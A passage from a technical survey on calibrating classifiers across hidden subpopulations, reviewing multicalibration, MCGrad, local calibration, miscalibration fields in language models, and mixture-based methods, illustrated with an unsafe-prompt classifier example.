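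Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested multicalibration on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60. They compared ordinary training alone with training followed by standard recalibration, the original multicalibration algorithm, or a 2023 alternative by Haghtalab and colleagues. They generally set aside part of the training data for the later steps, so no method had more labels than another. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times.

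The table gives some of their results for the worst group in each dataset, measured by a smoothed version of the ECE. MEPS is a survey of medical expenditure, and Civil Comments is a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

| Data and classifier | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm | Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
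| MEPS, neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| MEPS, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Civil Comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Amazon reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

On four of the five tabular datasets, multicalibration did little or nothing for classifiers that were already well calibrated, such as neural networks and random forests. On the fifth, which covers mortgage applications, it reduced their worst-group error by 3 to 7 points. It improved naive Bayes a great deal on all five, but isotonic regression often helped nearly as much. On text and images, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, and isotonic regression did so in four.

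Multicalibration was also hard to tune, because the best settings varied between datasets and classifiers, and many settings gave no improvement. For neural networks on the mortgage data, the lowest worst-group error came from holding back 40% of the training data, which reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst-group error is then low enough.

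On MEPS, the original algorithm has identical figures for all six types of classifier, including an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the neural network alone. The best setting probably gave all the training data to the multicalibration step and left the classifiers untrained, which would make the six results a single result repeated.

### Noise in the worst group

A bigger difficulty is that the worst of many groups is often the one with the noisiest estimate. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose dividing each group's calibration error by the error that chance alone would produce before taking the maximum. They predicted which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer, and checked calibration on up to 1,000 randomly generated groups. Isotonic regression clearly improved overall calibration, and the scaled measure fell from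 0.057 to 0.017, but the unscaled worst-group error rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

Isotonic regression reduced the error over the whole population to the level expected from chance, but the worst group was still about six standard deviations from perfect calibration. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, even after searching 1,000 groups. Isotonic regression still did better on this data than a procedure designed for multicalibration.

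Hansen and colleagues used the unscaled maximum. They excluded groups smaller than 0.5% of a dataset, but in a dataset of 10,000 people, such as MEPS, that still allows groups of about 50. If 17% of a group that size are positive, the observed rate has a standard error of 5 points. They repeated each experiment with different training and validation data but the same test data, so their error bars don't include this sampling noise. Differences of 1 or 2 points on the small datasets are therefore weak evidence for either side.

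Scaling also has a drawback, because a group of 100 cases needs a gap ten times as large as a group of 10,000 to count equally. Under a pooled map, the regime with fewer cases has the larger error, so the scaled measure gives the least weight to the regimes where the problem is likely to be worst. Scaling is reasonable for deciding what can be proved from the data, but less so for identifying the people a classifier might harm.

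### MCGrad

The best evidence for the extra step comes from *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which describes an algorithm of the same name. The team, based at Meta, includes most of the people behind the scaled measure. They found that engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, so users of MCGrad list features and the algorithm identifies the groups.

MCGrad fits a series of small decision trees to the classifier's remaining errors. The trees take as inputs the listed features and the classifier's current probability. One branch might contain Portuguese prompts under 50 words with a probability above 0.7, a cell that the original algorithm would have to check from a list. After each round, the corrected probability replaces the old one as an input, and MCGrad fits a new set of trees to the errors that remain. The rounds stop when the loss on held-out cases no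 longer falls. If the first round doesn't reduce that loss, the classifier stays unchanged.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 tabular datasets, using the scaled measure and a large set of automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced the worst-group error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. On the groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined by hand, MCGrad reduced it by 54%, isotonic regression by 16% and the original algorithm by 36%.

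The amount of data made a large difference. MCGrad achieved reductions of only 3% and 4% on the two smallest datasets, with 11,000 and 30,000 cases, but 93% on one with 3.2 million. The initial classifier was always logistic regression, so some of the improvement presumably came from patterns that a linear model can't represent. Boosted trees trained from the start might have captured them too.

The results from deployment partly answer that objection. On one of Meta's platforms, 27 live classifiers were already boosted trees with Platt scaling, and replacing Platt scaling with MCGrad gave significantly better results in 24 of them. On another platform, MCGrad improved the ECE of 86% of 120 classifiers, with a median reduction of 54%.

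In a second round of tests, on 65 classifiers, ECE rose by 26% or more for a tenth of them. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes, including test data that clearly came from a different population than the training data. But a deployed classifier can face a different population without anyone making a mistake. They also warn that MCGrad may do harm under concept drift. Whether calibration within groups survives a change of population is a separate question.

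Tax and colleagues say that their findings contradict those of Hansen and colleagues on isotonic regression. The deployment results cannot settle this, because MCGrad was compared with Platt scaling or no recalibration, and the published figures cover whole populations instead of groups. MCGrad also often improved the ranking of cases, which is more informative. In four recent deployments, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on ranking, rose by 1 to 33%. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of two cases, so MCGrad must have used the features to separate cases with similar scores, as it should if it is reducing grouping loss.

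The two sets of results can be reconciled because a correction helps when the gap is larger than the error in estimating it. With a good classifier and 10,000 cases, most gaps are too small to estimate reliably. Corrections can help much more with millions of cases or a weaker classifier.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that methods of this type achieve multicalibration if the trees can confine a correction to a range of scores within a group. If the trees can only shift whole groups, the average probability in each group will be right, but the classifier may still be miscalibrated at particular scores. The method rounds the probabilities once at the end instead of in every iteration. It does not necessarily need fewer labels than the standard algorithms.

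### Groups for text

Tabular data has columns such as age and occupation that can define groups, but a prompt is only text, so Hansen and colleagues defined groups by keywords. Their groups in Civil Comments included comments that mention "Muslim" or "Black", because an underconfident toxicity classifier might leave up hate speech against those people. For Amazon reviews, they used words such as "book", "food" and "tech".

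Any other function of the text can also define groups. A safety team could use language, length or topic, or have a language model answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each prompt. It could also infer groups from clusters of similar texts. Tax and colleagues suggest running MCGrad on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, but they have not tested this. According to Hansen and colleagues, Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration in 2024 to improve language models' confidence scores. Detommaso's team also had trouble with the standard algorithm, and dealt with it by stopping early and adapting the bins to the data.

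Labels are often scarce. A company may have confirmed unsafe prompts and plenty of unlabelled traffic, but no verified safe prompts. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows that this can be enough to check calibration in a cell. The calculation multiplies the prevalence by the fraction of positives that fall in the cell, then divides by the fraction of all cases that fall in it, as LaSCal does for a bin of scores.

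Suppose 20% of all prompts are unsafe, and a cell holds 6% of the confirmed unsafe prompts and 2% of the traffic. The rate of unsafe prompts in the cell is then 0.20 × 0.06 / 0.02, or 0.60. If the average stated probability there is 0.80, it is 20 points too high. But if the true prevalence is 25%, the rate is 0.75 and the stated probability is only 5 points too high. The method therefore depends on knowing the prevalence, which label shift changes. The confirmed unsafe prompts must also be a random sample of all unsafe prompts, and prompts collected from user complaints, for example, are unlikely to be.

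In tests on four tabular datasets, estimates of this kind mostly agreed with estimates from full labels. Futami and Ishida also recalibrated a text classifier on Civil Comments without full labels, which reduced both its ECE and its multicalibration error. Across the image and text tests, Platt scaling, a simple method, did particularly well on ECE when adapted to incomplete labels. Hansen and colleagues also found a simple method hard to beat.

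### Calibrated scores and equal error rates

Someone concerned with fairness might want a classifier to be calibrated in every group and to make mistakes at the same rate in every group. In general, this is impossible when the groups have different base rates.

Suppose half the prompts from one app are unsafe, compared with 18% from another. A classifier gives every prompt a probability of being unsafe of either 0.9 or 0.1, is perfectly calibrated in both apps, and blocks the prompts that score 0.9. In the first app, half the prompts score 0.9, so the classifier blocks 10% of the safe prompts and misses 10% of the unsafe ones. In the second, a tenth of the prompts score 0.9, so it blocks about 1% of the safe prompts but misses half of the unsafe ones.

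A similar conflict arises without a threshold. Let π be a group's base rate, a the average score of its positives and b the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the average score equal to the base rate, so π = πa + (1 − π)b, which rearranges to

π / (1 − π) = b / (1 − a).

Two groups with the same a and b must therefore have the same base rate. The only exception is a perfect classifier, for which a is 1 and b is 0.

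Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates do not necessarily indicate discrimination. In their example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The sunny days in the first city had a much higher forecast chance of rain than those in the second, but nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny. They accept that a decision-maker may still want to equalise error rates deliberately, for instance to offset past discrimination. One way is to set a different threshold for each group, but then two prompts with the same chance of being unsafe can be treated differently.

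## Finding the miscalibrated regions from a classifier's own errors

Multicalibration covers only groups someone can define in advance. In complex domains such as language, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prefer to start with the classifier's errors on labelled cases and look for regions where those errors tend to be in the same direction.

These methods all use the residual, y − f, where f is the stated probability and y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. An unsafe prompt that scores 0.8 has a residual of 0.2, and a safe one has −0.8. In the running example, 95% of the English prompts and 55% of the Portuguese prompts with that score are unsafe, so the residuals average +0.15 in English and −0.25 in Portuguese. A single residual reveals almost nothing about calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 produces residuals of 0.2 and −0.8. Every method therefore averages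 residuals over similar cases, and the methods differ mainly in how similarity is defined.

### Hidden heterogeneity

In *Hidden Heterogeneity*, Wagstaff and Dietterich (2022) use the title phrase for cases to which a classifier gives about the same probability, even though their features would separate them into subpopulations with different true rates. In their extreme example, a collection contains 60% cats and 40% birds, and the classifier gives every animal a 60% chance of being a cat, even though counting legs would distinguish the cats from the birds.

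They measure heterogeneity around a given case by training a small classifier, an ensemble of 50 decision trees, only on labelled cases with similar stated probabilities. The measure is how much this local classifier lowers the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, summed over the classes. In the running example, a local classifier that learned to tell the two languages apart would lower the score by 0.075, which is twice the grouping loss because the sum counts both classes.

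Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate grouping loss in a related way. They divide the cases with a given score into regions and take the variance of the positive rates between regions. If the cases scoring 0.7 split into two equal regions with rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. This leaves out differences within each region, so this kind of search can show that heterogeneity exists but not that it is absent. They also subtract the variation that binning creates, since two regions in a wide bin may differ only because one has higher scores.

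To correct a stated probability, Wagstaff and Dietterich replace it with the rate of positives among labelled cases, weighted by their similarity to the case in question. They measure similarity by training a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on the features and the stated probabilities. The similarity of two cases is the fraction of trees in which they land in the same leaf. A variant drops cases whose similarity falls below a cutoff, which is stricter where the measured heterogeneity is larger.

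The table gives their Brier scores for telling handwritten 4s from 9s, with 3,000 labelled cases for recalibration.

| Classifier | No recalibration | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Similarity weighting | Similarity weighting with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.493 | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Boosted trees | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.052 | 0.041 |

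These gains look large, but the original classifiers were trained on only 500 cases, while recalibration used 3,000. With the cutoff, all six classifiers reached between 97 and 98% accuracy, including naive Bayes, which started at 75%. The procedure seems mostly to have built a new classifier from the larger set of labels. Retraining on all 3,500 cases would be a fairer comparison than Platt scaling, which can use the extra labels only to fit two parameters. Wagstaff and Dietterich mention that someone who detects heterogeneity could train a new classifier instead.

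In their results, similarity weighting generally did badly with small calibration sets. It needed about 500 labels to help naive Bayes much and about 1,500 to show an advantage with the random forest. On three image networks, where measured heterogeneity was only 0.01 to 0.03, temperature scaling or isotonic regression did best. They recommend such pooled maps when heterogeneity is low or labels are scarce.

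### Local calibration

Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, compare each case only with others in the same confidence bin, and give more weight to those nearby in a feature space. Their local calibration error at a case x is

LCE(x) = | Σ k(x, xᵢ) (pᵢ − cᵢ) / Σ k(x, xᵢ) |,

where pᵢ is the confidence in case i, cᵢ is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 otherwise, and k is a weight that falls with distance. A bandwidth controls how fast it falls. With a very large bandwidth all cases in the bin count equally, and the formula gives the ordinary error of the bin. With a very small one, each case is compared with its own outcome, which is nearly all noise.

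They applied this to an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the best-calibrated bin, the overall error was 0.0061, but the local error averaged 0.0411. Part of the difference must be noise, because the absolute value of a noisy average is positive even when calibration is perfect. With 100 equally weighted cases at 90% accuracy, chance alone would produce an average absolute error of about 0.024. When the weights are unequal, the noise depends on the effective size of the neighbourhood, 1/Σw², where the weights w add up to 1. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) uses this quantity to bound the error of local averages for classifiers with many classes.

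Luo and colleagues' recalibration method, LoRe, replaces each confidence with the weighted accuracy of the neighbours in its bin. They tested it on groups whose labels it did not use, such as American communities classified by their largest racial group. Over four such tests, LoRe reduced the largest error in any bin of any group by 50% on average, and by 24% compared with the best pooled map. It also did better than recalibrating each group separately with the group labels, presumably because small groups have too few cases to fit their own maps.

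The measure is noisy, though. The smallest test set had 500 communities in five groups, so with 15 bins per group, each cell would contain fewer than seven communities on average. Luo and colleagues repeated that test 60 times with different random splits, which makes the ranking of the methods more credible than the size of the errors.

Local rates can also make good probabilities worse. In *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, Wang, Yu and Ming (2026) simulated a two-class problem with known true probabilities and estimated each probability from the 50 nearest labelled cases. Where the true probability was between 0.35 and 0.65, the local estimates were off by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.107 for the classifier. Over all cases, though, they were off by 0.106, compared with 0.094 for the classifier.

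Wang and colleagues therefore move the output of an ordinary recalibration map only part of the way towards the local rate. If the map is off by d and the local rate is unbiased with sampling variance v, the weight on the local rate that minimises the expected squared error is d²/(d² + v). With fifty neighbours and a rate near one half, v is 0.005. The best weight is then 0.93 when d is 0.25, but only 0.15 when d is 0.03. Because d is not known beforehand, they choose the weight for each new case by checking which mixture best predicts the labels of its neighbours.

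### The miscalibration field

Luo and colleagues took their feature space from existing networks, which tend to place inputs with similar content together. A classifier's errors may follow some other pattern. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead learn a representation for the purpose of finding the errors. Their target is the miscalibration field,

δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | x) − f(x),

which is the average residual at the input x. It is negative where the classifier's probability is too high and positive where it is too low. They do not assume a fixed number of regimes, as a mixture model would.

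A neural network φ turns each input into a list of numbers, and the estimate at x is a weighted average of the residuals rᵢ of the labelled training cases:

δ̂(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

The bandwidth σ again controls how fast the weights fall with distance. For language models, the input to φ is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt.

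Training adjusts φ to maximise the average of δ̂², which favours representations that separate opposing errors. For the English and Portuguese prompts that score 0.8, the average is zero if φ mixes the two languages, because the residuals in each neighbourhood cancel. It rises to 0.0375, exactly the grouping loss at that score, if φ separates them.

Unfortunately, φ could make the average of δ̂² much larger by placing every prompt far from all the others, because each estimate would then equal the prompt's own residual. At a score of 0.8 with 80% positives, the average would be 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, more than four times the value for the correct answer. Almost all of the increase would come from fitting noise.

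A penalty prevents this. The mass of a case is the sum of its weights K to all the training cases, including a weight of 1 to itself. Whenever the mass is below a minimum, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set at 20, the training loss increases by λ times the square of the shortfall, averaged over cases. An isolated case has a mass of 1 and a shortfall of 19. With λ at 0.001, isolating every case would add a penalty of 0.36, much more than the 0.16 by which it could lower the rest of the loss.

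They prove that the variance of the estimate is at most a constant divided by the mass. Training compares cases in batches of 1,024, but estimates for new cases draw on up to 20,000 training cases, so a mass of 20 in training corresponds to a mass of almost 400 for a new case. The standard error would then be at most about 0.025. The proof treats φ as fixed, but in practice the residuals determine φ. Whether the learned representation recovers the true pattern remains an open theoretical question.

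The bandwidth and λ cannot be chosen by training loss, because losses under different settings are not comparable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead add the estimated field to the stated probabilities of separate validation cases and keep the settings with the lowest Brier score. This criterion is sensible because the average residual at an input is the correction that minimises expected squared error there. A field that had memorised training residuals would raise the validation score. In synthetic tests, choosing settings this way instead of by the true field lowered the correlation with that field by a median of only 0.008, but by up to 0.56 when the miscalibration was weakest.

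### From the field to a corrected probability

The simplest correction would be f + δ̂, but an inaccurate estimate can push that sum below 0 or above 1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a formula that cannot leave the range:

f − f × tanh(α|δ̂|) if δ̂ is negative,

f + (1 − f) × tanh(α|δ̂|) otherwise.

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and the scale α, chosen on the validation cases, sets the strength of the correction. For a prompt with a probability of 0.8, an estimated field of −0.25 and a scale of 1, tanh(0.25) is about 0.245. The correction is therefore 0.8 × 0.245, or 0.196, which lowers the probability to about 0.60.

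The estimated field in this case is exactly right for a Portuguese prompt, whose true probability is 0.55. Scaling the field by 1.3 would give that probability, but would raise the English prompts only from 0.80 to 0.84, and their true rate is 0.95. A scale of 6.5 would correct the English prompts but cut the Portuguese ones to 0.06. No single scale works for both, because the formula multiplies upward corrections by the small distance to 1 and downward corrections by the larger distance to 0. Adding the field directly to the classifier's probabilities and truncating the results at 0 and 1 would give exact values here.

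### Tests on synthetic data and language models

On the synthetic three-cluster data described earlier, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. The method used only the inputs, probabilities and outcomes, not the cluster labels.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested the method on miscalibration that varied in smooth waves across the input space. It did well except when the waves were both weak and closely spaced. A network trained to predict each residual directly failed to find the closely spaced waves, even when it was much larger and trained for three times as long, presumably because individual residuals are so noisy.

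The main study covered twelve language models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, all without the training that turns a model into an assistant. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover many subjects, and MedMCQA covers medicine. On these three, the classifier's probability was the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and a correct answer counted as a positive. On HH-RLHF, the models predicted which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred.

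For each of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formed one region where the estimated field was below −0.05 and another where it was above 0.05. They compared the worse region's calibration error on test cases with the error over the whole test set, using a smoothed ECE. In 18 pairs, the gap was at least 0.06. Other cutoffs between 0.01 and 0.15 gave 14 to 20 such pairs. In several model families, the field varied more in larger models.

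They report that the worse region in those 18 pairs contained 41% of the test cases on average. But the sizes they list for the individual pairs average only 26% and range from under 1% to 48%. By either average, most of the regions are too large to dismiss as a few odd cases.

The field can vary even without hidden regimes. If a model is overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones, the field will differ between inputs, but an ordinary recalibration map could correct it. The comparison with isotonic regression and temperature scaling is therefore more informative than the count of 18. Both maps improved calibration over the test set as a whole, but their effects were inconsistent inside the discovered regions, and they often worsened calibration where it had been good. Correcting with the field reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without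 worsening calibration elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was greatest where the field varied most.

This is fairly good evidence that some errors depend on more than the score. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the regions came from the same field that made the corrections. Groups defined independently, such as the subjects in MMLU, would give a more neutral comparison.

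### Whether the regions are real

Anyone who searches thousands of residuals for regions where they skew in one direction will find some by chance. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the labels of the training and validation cases, repeated the entire procedure, and measured the gap on test cases with their true labels. They did this 20 times for each of six pairs that had shown moderate or high variation.

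| Benchmark and model | Gap with real labels | Average gap with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real gap was larger in all six. But shuffled labels produced a gap of 0.063 for Qwen3-8B, which would have passed the threshold of 0.06. Seven of the 18 pairs that passed had gaps below 0.07, so some of those seven could be spurious.

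Shuffling is also an imperfect test of the hypothesis. Once the labels are shuffled, every case has the same chance of being positive, so high scores are too high and low scores are too low, a real pattern that the method can learn. Shuffling labels only among cases with similar scores would be better, because it would preserve errors that depend on the score alone and remove those that depend on anything else, which are the errors the test is looking for.

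A second check resampled the test cases to obtain confidence intervals. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the 95% interval for the gap was 0.116 to 0.148, and many of the other large gaps also had intervals well above zero. The resampling kept the field and the regions fixed, so the intervals leave out any error in finding the regions. They can also look too precise. Gemma-3-1b on MMLU-Pro had a gap of 0.110 with an interval of 0.069 to 0.148, but the region contained 0.7% of about 1,200 test questions, or roughly eight, which is far too few to judge calibration.

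Repeating the procedure with different random seeds gave similar fields, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 between runs. The runs agreed on the direction of the error for 79 to 91% of cases. For the other 9 to 21%, whether the probability went up or down depended on the seed, although most of these cases probably had fields near zero.

These results required many labels. The benchmarks had between 12,000 and 193,000 labelled cases, and four fifths of them were used to learn the field. On MMLU-Pro, the smallest benchmark, the interval for the gap reached zero for eight of the twelve models.

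Whether such regions exist also depends on the data. In *FALCON-Discover*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) looked for regions where confident errors (wrong predictions made with at least 90% confidence) are concentrated. They ranked cases by warning signs such as a lack of similar training cases, disagreement among neighbours, and predictions that change when the input moves slightly towards a neighbour. Of the seven tabular datasets they tested, some had strong concentrations of confident errors, others had less clear ones, and the rest had too few confident errors to judge. They add that, without further assumptions, no finite set of held-out cases can guarantee that a method will identify such regions.

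### Regions found before a shift

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that the method may miss failures under deployment conditions. They split each benchmark at random, so their test cases came from the same population as the training cases, and their results don't show that the corrections still work when the mix of regimes changes.

A change in the mix of regimes may do less harm when the input reveals the regime. The true field for a Portuguese prompt is −0.25 however many Portuguese prompts arrive. But the estimate averages over a neighbourhood, which can contain both languages. Suppose a fifth of the cases around some Portuguese prompts are English. The average residual there is 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.25, or −0.17. After English falls from 50% to 13% of all prompts, its share of that neighbourhood drops to under 4%, and the correct average becomes −0.24. The old correction is now 7 points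 too small, but the pooled map with no correction is 17 points too high across all prompts scoring 0.8. The change of mix matters less when the representation separates the regimes better.

A weighted average returns a number even when every neighbour is far away, so inputs unlike any in the training data need a separate check. Wagstaff and Dietterich add up the similarities between a new case and all the labelled ones, and call the sum its calibration support. With 3,000 labelled images of 1s and 7s, the support of new digits clustered around 900. When they rotated all the new digits by 90 degrees, it clustered around 300. From such a fall, an operator can infer that the old labels may no longer apply, without collecting new ones. The support would not change with a shift between the two teams of reviewers, because the prompts would stay the same.

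## Treating regimes as unobserved components of a mixture

Some inputs do not reveal their regime with certainty. The word "chocolate" is spelled the same in English and Portuguese, so a prompt consisting only of that word could be in either language. Mixture models treat the population as a blend of unlabelled sources, called components, which here are the hidden regimes. Each input comes from one component, but an observer can only estimate how likely each one is.

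Bayes' rule gives the probability that a case with features x comes from component g:

p(g | x) = w_g p(x | g) / Σ w_j p(x | j), summing over the components j,

where w_g is the share of all cases that come from g, and p(x | g) is how common the features x are within g. If the two languages are equally common, and "chocolate" makes up 3 in 10,000 English prompts and 2 in 10,000 Portuguese ones, the prompt has a 60% chance of being English.

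### Charging errors to components

Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, define calibration within a component when membership is uncertain. In their setting, T cases arrive one at a time, and the forecaster gives each a probability p before seeing its outcome y. For each component g and each bin of stated probabilities, they define two errors:

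discriminant calibration error = | Σ (p − y) |, over the cases in the bin whose likeliest component is g;

likelihood calibration error = | Σ p(g | x) (p − y) |, over all cases in the bin.

The overall error is the largest value across all combinations of component and bin. Both measures are totals over T cases, so dividing by T gives the average per case.

Suppose 1,000 prompts in a bin each have a 60% chance of being English, and their stated probabilities are 10 percentage points too high on average. The errors add up to 100. The discriminant measure assigns all 100 to English, while the likelihood measure assigns 60 to English and 40 to Portuguese.

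A small component that overlaps a large one may not be the most likely source of any case. Its discriminant error is then zero no matter how badly calibrated the classifier is on that component, so the likelihood measure protects small regimes better. Dai and colleagues say the likelihood measure is also robust to changes in the components' shares.

### Clustering first, or covering every plausible clustering

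The natural procedure is to find the clusters and then calibrate within each one. Dai and colleagues analyse this procedure for a mixture of two round Gaussian clusters. The forecaster makes arbitrary predictions for the first n cases and uses their features to estimate the boundary between the clusters. It then runs a separate calibration algorithm on each side of the boundary.

Ignoring constants, clustering on the first n of T cases misassigns a fraction 1/√n of the rest. If T is a million, n = 10,000 loses 10,000 cases to clustering and misassigns about 1% of the rest, or another 10,000. With n = 1,000, about 32,000 cases would be misassigned, and n = 100,000 would lose 100,000 cases to clustering. With the best choice of n, the total error grows as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million cases.

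Their alternative uses the first cases, roughly √T of them, to build a finite list of membership functions that approximates every plausible clustering, so it doesn't need to locate the boundary. It then applies a multicalibration algorithm with these functions as the groups, allowing fractional membership. The total error grows as T^(1/2), which for a million cases is 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points per case instead of 1.

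Clustering first also requires well-separated clusters. Halving the distance between the two centres multiplies the error bound by about 2.5. The likelihood version requires separation too. Without it, the best known methods for estimating the components would imply a total error of about T^(12/13), or roughly 350,000 when T is one million. The bound for covering all clusterings does not depend on the separation.

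Calibrating for clusters can be easier than finding them. Suppose the clusters lie along a line and the data narrow the boundary to between 0.40 and 0.60. Finding the exact point might take a huge sample if the clusters overlap heavily. But a forecaster can be calibrated on the cases below 0.40, on those below 0.41, and so on up to 0.60. One of these groups nearly matches the true cluster, and calibration doesn't require knowing which one. The extra groups add little error because the error depends on the logarithm of their number.

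The constants can matter a great deal, though. For Gaussian clouds of any shape, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of features. Suppose there are two components and 1,000 features, which is a modest number for a language model's representation of a text. The T^(1/2) bound for a million cases is then at least a million, which guarantees nothing because no forecaster could do worse. For round clouds with the same numbers of components, features and cases, the bound is about 45,000 before logarithmic factors.

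*Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) clusters cases by an uncertainty score, then sets a separate threshold for each cluster. The guarantee is exact for each learned cluster if the clustering and the thresholds use different data, but reusing the same data adds an error term. Because cases with the same score always fall in the same cluster, the method cannot separate regimes that share a score.

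### Clusters in a classifier's features

Whether real regimes form clusters is an empirical question. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tried to recover unlabelled subclasses from image classifiers. They trained a classifier, clustered the activations of its second-to-last layer separately within each class, and then trained a new classifier to minimise the loss on the worst cluster.

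The table gives the accuracy on the worst true subclass. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds, and CelebA contains faces labelled as blond or not. In the altered MNIST, the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and 95% of the 8s are missing.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training on discovered clusters | Training on true subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
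| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |
| Altered MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

In a collection of skin lesion photographs, the method also found an unlabelled subclass. In 60% of runs, it split the images of benign lesions without a coloured patch into two clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy for 77% of the images in one cluster and under 7% in the other.

The clusters captured most of the rare cases but also included many other images. One contained at least 90% of the blond men in CelebA, but blond men might be as little as 13% of that cluster. For water birds on land, the figures were 95% and 15%. Such a cluster can help training but would be a poor basis for recalibration. If rare cases make up 15% of a cluster and their probabilities are 25 points too high, while the rest are calibrated, the average gap is under 4 points. Lowering every probability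 in the cluster by that amount would leave the rare cases about 21 points too high and make the others about 4 points too low.

Sohoni and colleagues reported accuracy and ranking but not calibration, and their setup differs from hidden regimes in ways that matter for calibration. Each of their subclasses belongs entirely to one class, so the rate of positives within it is always 0 or 1. They also cluster each class separately, so a new case can't be matched to a set of clusters without its label. Training for the worst cluster also gives rare cases extra weight, which may move the predicted probabilities away from the frequencies in the original data.

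They argue that subclasses with very different accuracy must be at least partly separable in the classifier's features, because cases with identical features get identical predictions. The argument holds when the subclass determines the label, but not for the two teams of reviewers, who give different verdicts on prompts with identical features.

*Clustered Calibration* (2025) aims to find the subpopulations that a classifier has implicitly learned and to calibrate within them, a step that Sohoni and colleagues left out. This is meant to complement multicalibration on groups chosen in advance.

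### When the outcome depends on the component

Dai and colleagues assume that the outcome does not depend on the component once the features are known. This assumption holds for the English and Portuguese prompts but not for the two teams of reviewers.

With the two teams, every prompt that scores 0.8 has the same chance of going to team A, so the likelihood measure would give every such prompt the same weight for A. The errors would then cancel within each team as they do overall. Both teams would appear perfectly calibrated, although 0.8 is 15 points too low for A and 25 points too high for B.

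Alabdulmohsin and colleagues address this harder case. They begin with a proof that the standard corrections err under latent shift. The covariate-shift correction errs because it keeps the old p(y | x). For label shift, the error in the corrected probability is

Σ p(y | x, u) p(u | x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × [q(y) / p(y) − q(u) / p(u)], summing over the regimes u,

where p refers to the old population and q to the new one. The correction scales each regime's contribution by the change in the frequency of the outcome, when it should scale it by the change in the regime's share. The last bracket can be zero for every regime only if all the shares change by the same factor. Because the shares add up to 1 both before and after, that factor must be 1, which means no shift.

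The brackets therefore cannot all be zero, but terms of opposite sign can still cancel. They cancel when the regime affects the input only through the outcome, which is why the label-shift correction was exact in the earlier example where regimes differed only in prevalence. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the regime directly affects the input.

Suppose half of all prompts score 0.8 and the other half score 0.1, and both teams find 10% of the lower-scoring prompts unsafe. When team A's share falls from 62.5% to 20%, the true unsafe rates at the two scores become 0.63 and 0.10, and prevalence falls from 45% to 36.5%. The covariate-shift correction leaves the probabilities at 0.80 and 0.10. The label-shift correction gives 0.74 and 0.07, even with the exact new prevalence.

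### Identifying regimes from a proxy

To do better, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues need data from the old population on the input, the outcome, a proxy for the regime, and a concept. The concept is a variable through which the input has all its influence on the outcome within each regime. In their medical example, it might be a doctor's summary of an infection. They need only inputs from the new population.

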